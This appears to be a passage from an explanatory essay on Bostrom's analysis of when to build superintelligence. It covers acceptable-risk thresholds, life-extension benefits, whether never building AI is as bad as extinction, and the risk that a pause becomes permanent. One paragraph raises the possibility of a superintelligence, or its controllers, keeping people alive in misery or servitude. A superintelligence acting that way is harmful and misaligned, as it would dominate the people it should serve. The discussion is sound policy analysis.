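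Some critics question the figure of 1,400 years. It could be much too low or much too high, or the benefits might go only to the rich. Such doubts lower the limit on acceptable risk less than you might expect. Suppose a successful superintelligence has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves lifespans unchanged. The limit falls from 97% to about 77%. With a 1% chance, it is still 25%. The limit stays this high because even a small chance of an enormous lifespan raises the average substantially. Anyone who distrusts gambles on small chances of huge benefits in the distant future has the same reason to distrust this one.

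A more damaging objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research or narrower kinds of AI. The paper tests what would happen if death rates fell but doesn't estimate how likely that is. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, and says that if we became confident of a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He thinks progress has been slow so far. But faster progress would make waiting less harmful, which is a good reason to fund research on ageing whatever one thinks about AI.

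The models also include no outcome worse than death. Critics worry that a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep others alive in misery or servitude. If that is possible, even someone who cared only about their own future would have to weigh the chance of something worse than dying.

### Would never building AI be as bad as extinction?

Some people who take the impersonal view argue that humanity could also lose nearly everything by being too careful. They think advanced AI is probably necessary for settling other star systems and for overcoming the hazards that would otherwise end our species. If so, a world that never builds it might survive for a very long time but would achieve only a tiny fraction of its potential. They conclude that this loss would be on the same scale as extinction. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation partly supports this conclusion.

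Whether they are right depends on how we value potential. Let the best realistic future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let s be the value of a future without advanced AI. Never building advanced AI then loses 1 − s, while extinction loses 1. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, s could be tiny. A population of a billion on Earth, with lifespans of 100 years, would add up to 10^16 lives over a billion years. If a civilisation spread across the stars could contain 10^30 lives, s is about 10^−14, and never building advanced AI is almost exactly as bad as extinction.

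But 10^16 is more than a million times the number of people alive today. Someone who cares most that humanity goes on, that people live well, and that they keep creating and discovering might put s at a half or more, because they would see a long and happy future on Earth as a great success. Extinction would then be at least twice as bad as never building AI.

If the choice is now or never, s also sets the highest risk worth taking. Building is better when (1 − x) is greater than s, so the limit is 1 − s. Bostrom's 97% comes from setting s to 40 years out of 1,400. Anyone who says that stagnation is as bad as extinction is therefore committed to accepting almost any risk to avoid it, if there will never be another chance.

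That last condition is the weakest part of the argument, because people who decide against building AI this century can change their minds in the next. A 1,000-year ban would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future, so it would hardly matter on the impersonal view. But it would be permanent for people alive today, and may therefore be a disaster on a person-affecting view.

A temporary ban could still become permanent in practice. Bostrom suggests that each generation might keep putting off its end, because the people in charge are usually healthy enough to gain by waiting. He thinks this risk is greatest with a strictly enforced global ban, since nobody could continue the work, and least when only the leading developer pauses, since its rivals will soon catch up.

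Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on the risk that it never ends. Suppose building now has a 90% chance of success, and a pause would raise that to 95% if it ended but has a 10% chance of never ending. If s, the value of a permanent pause relative to success, is close to zero, the pause lowers the expected value of the future from 0.90 to about 0.86. If s is a half, the pause raises it to about 0.91. With only a 2% chance of never ending, the pause is better in both cases.

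A ban would probably not last forever, whereas extinction is permanent. Every later generation would have to keep the ban, in every country able to build the technology. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI is what would make it feasible to enforce a policy for millions of years, so a world that had given up AGI should find this much harder.

But a very long ban wouldn't be safe. Ord's estimates imply a yearly risk of 0.07% from hazards other than AI. At that rate, humanity would have only an even chance of surviving for 1,000 years, and could die out before lifting the ban.
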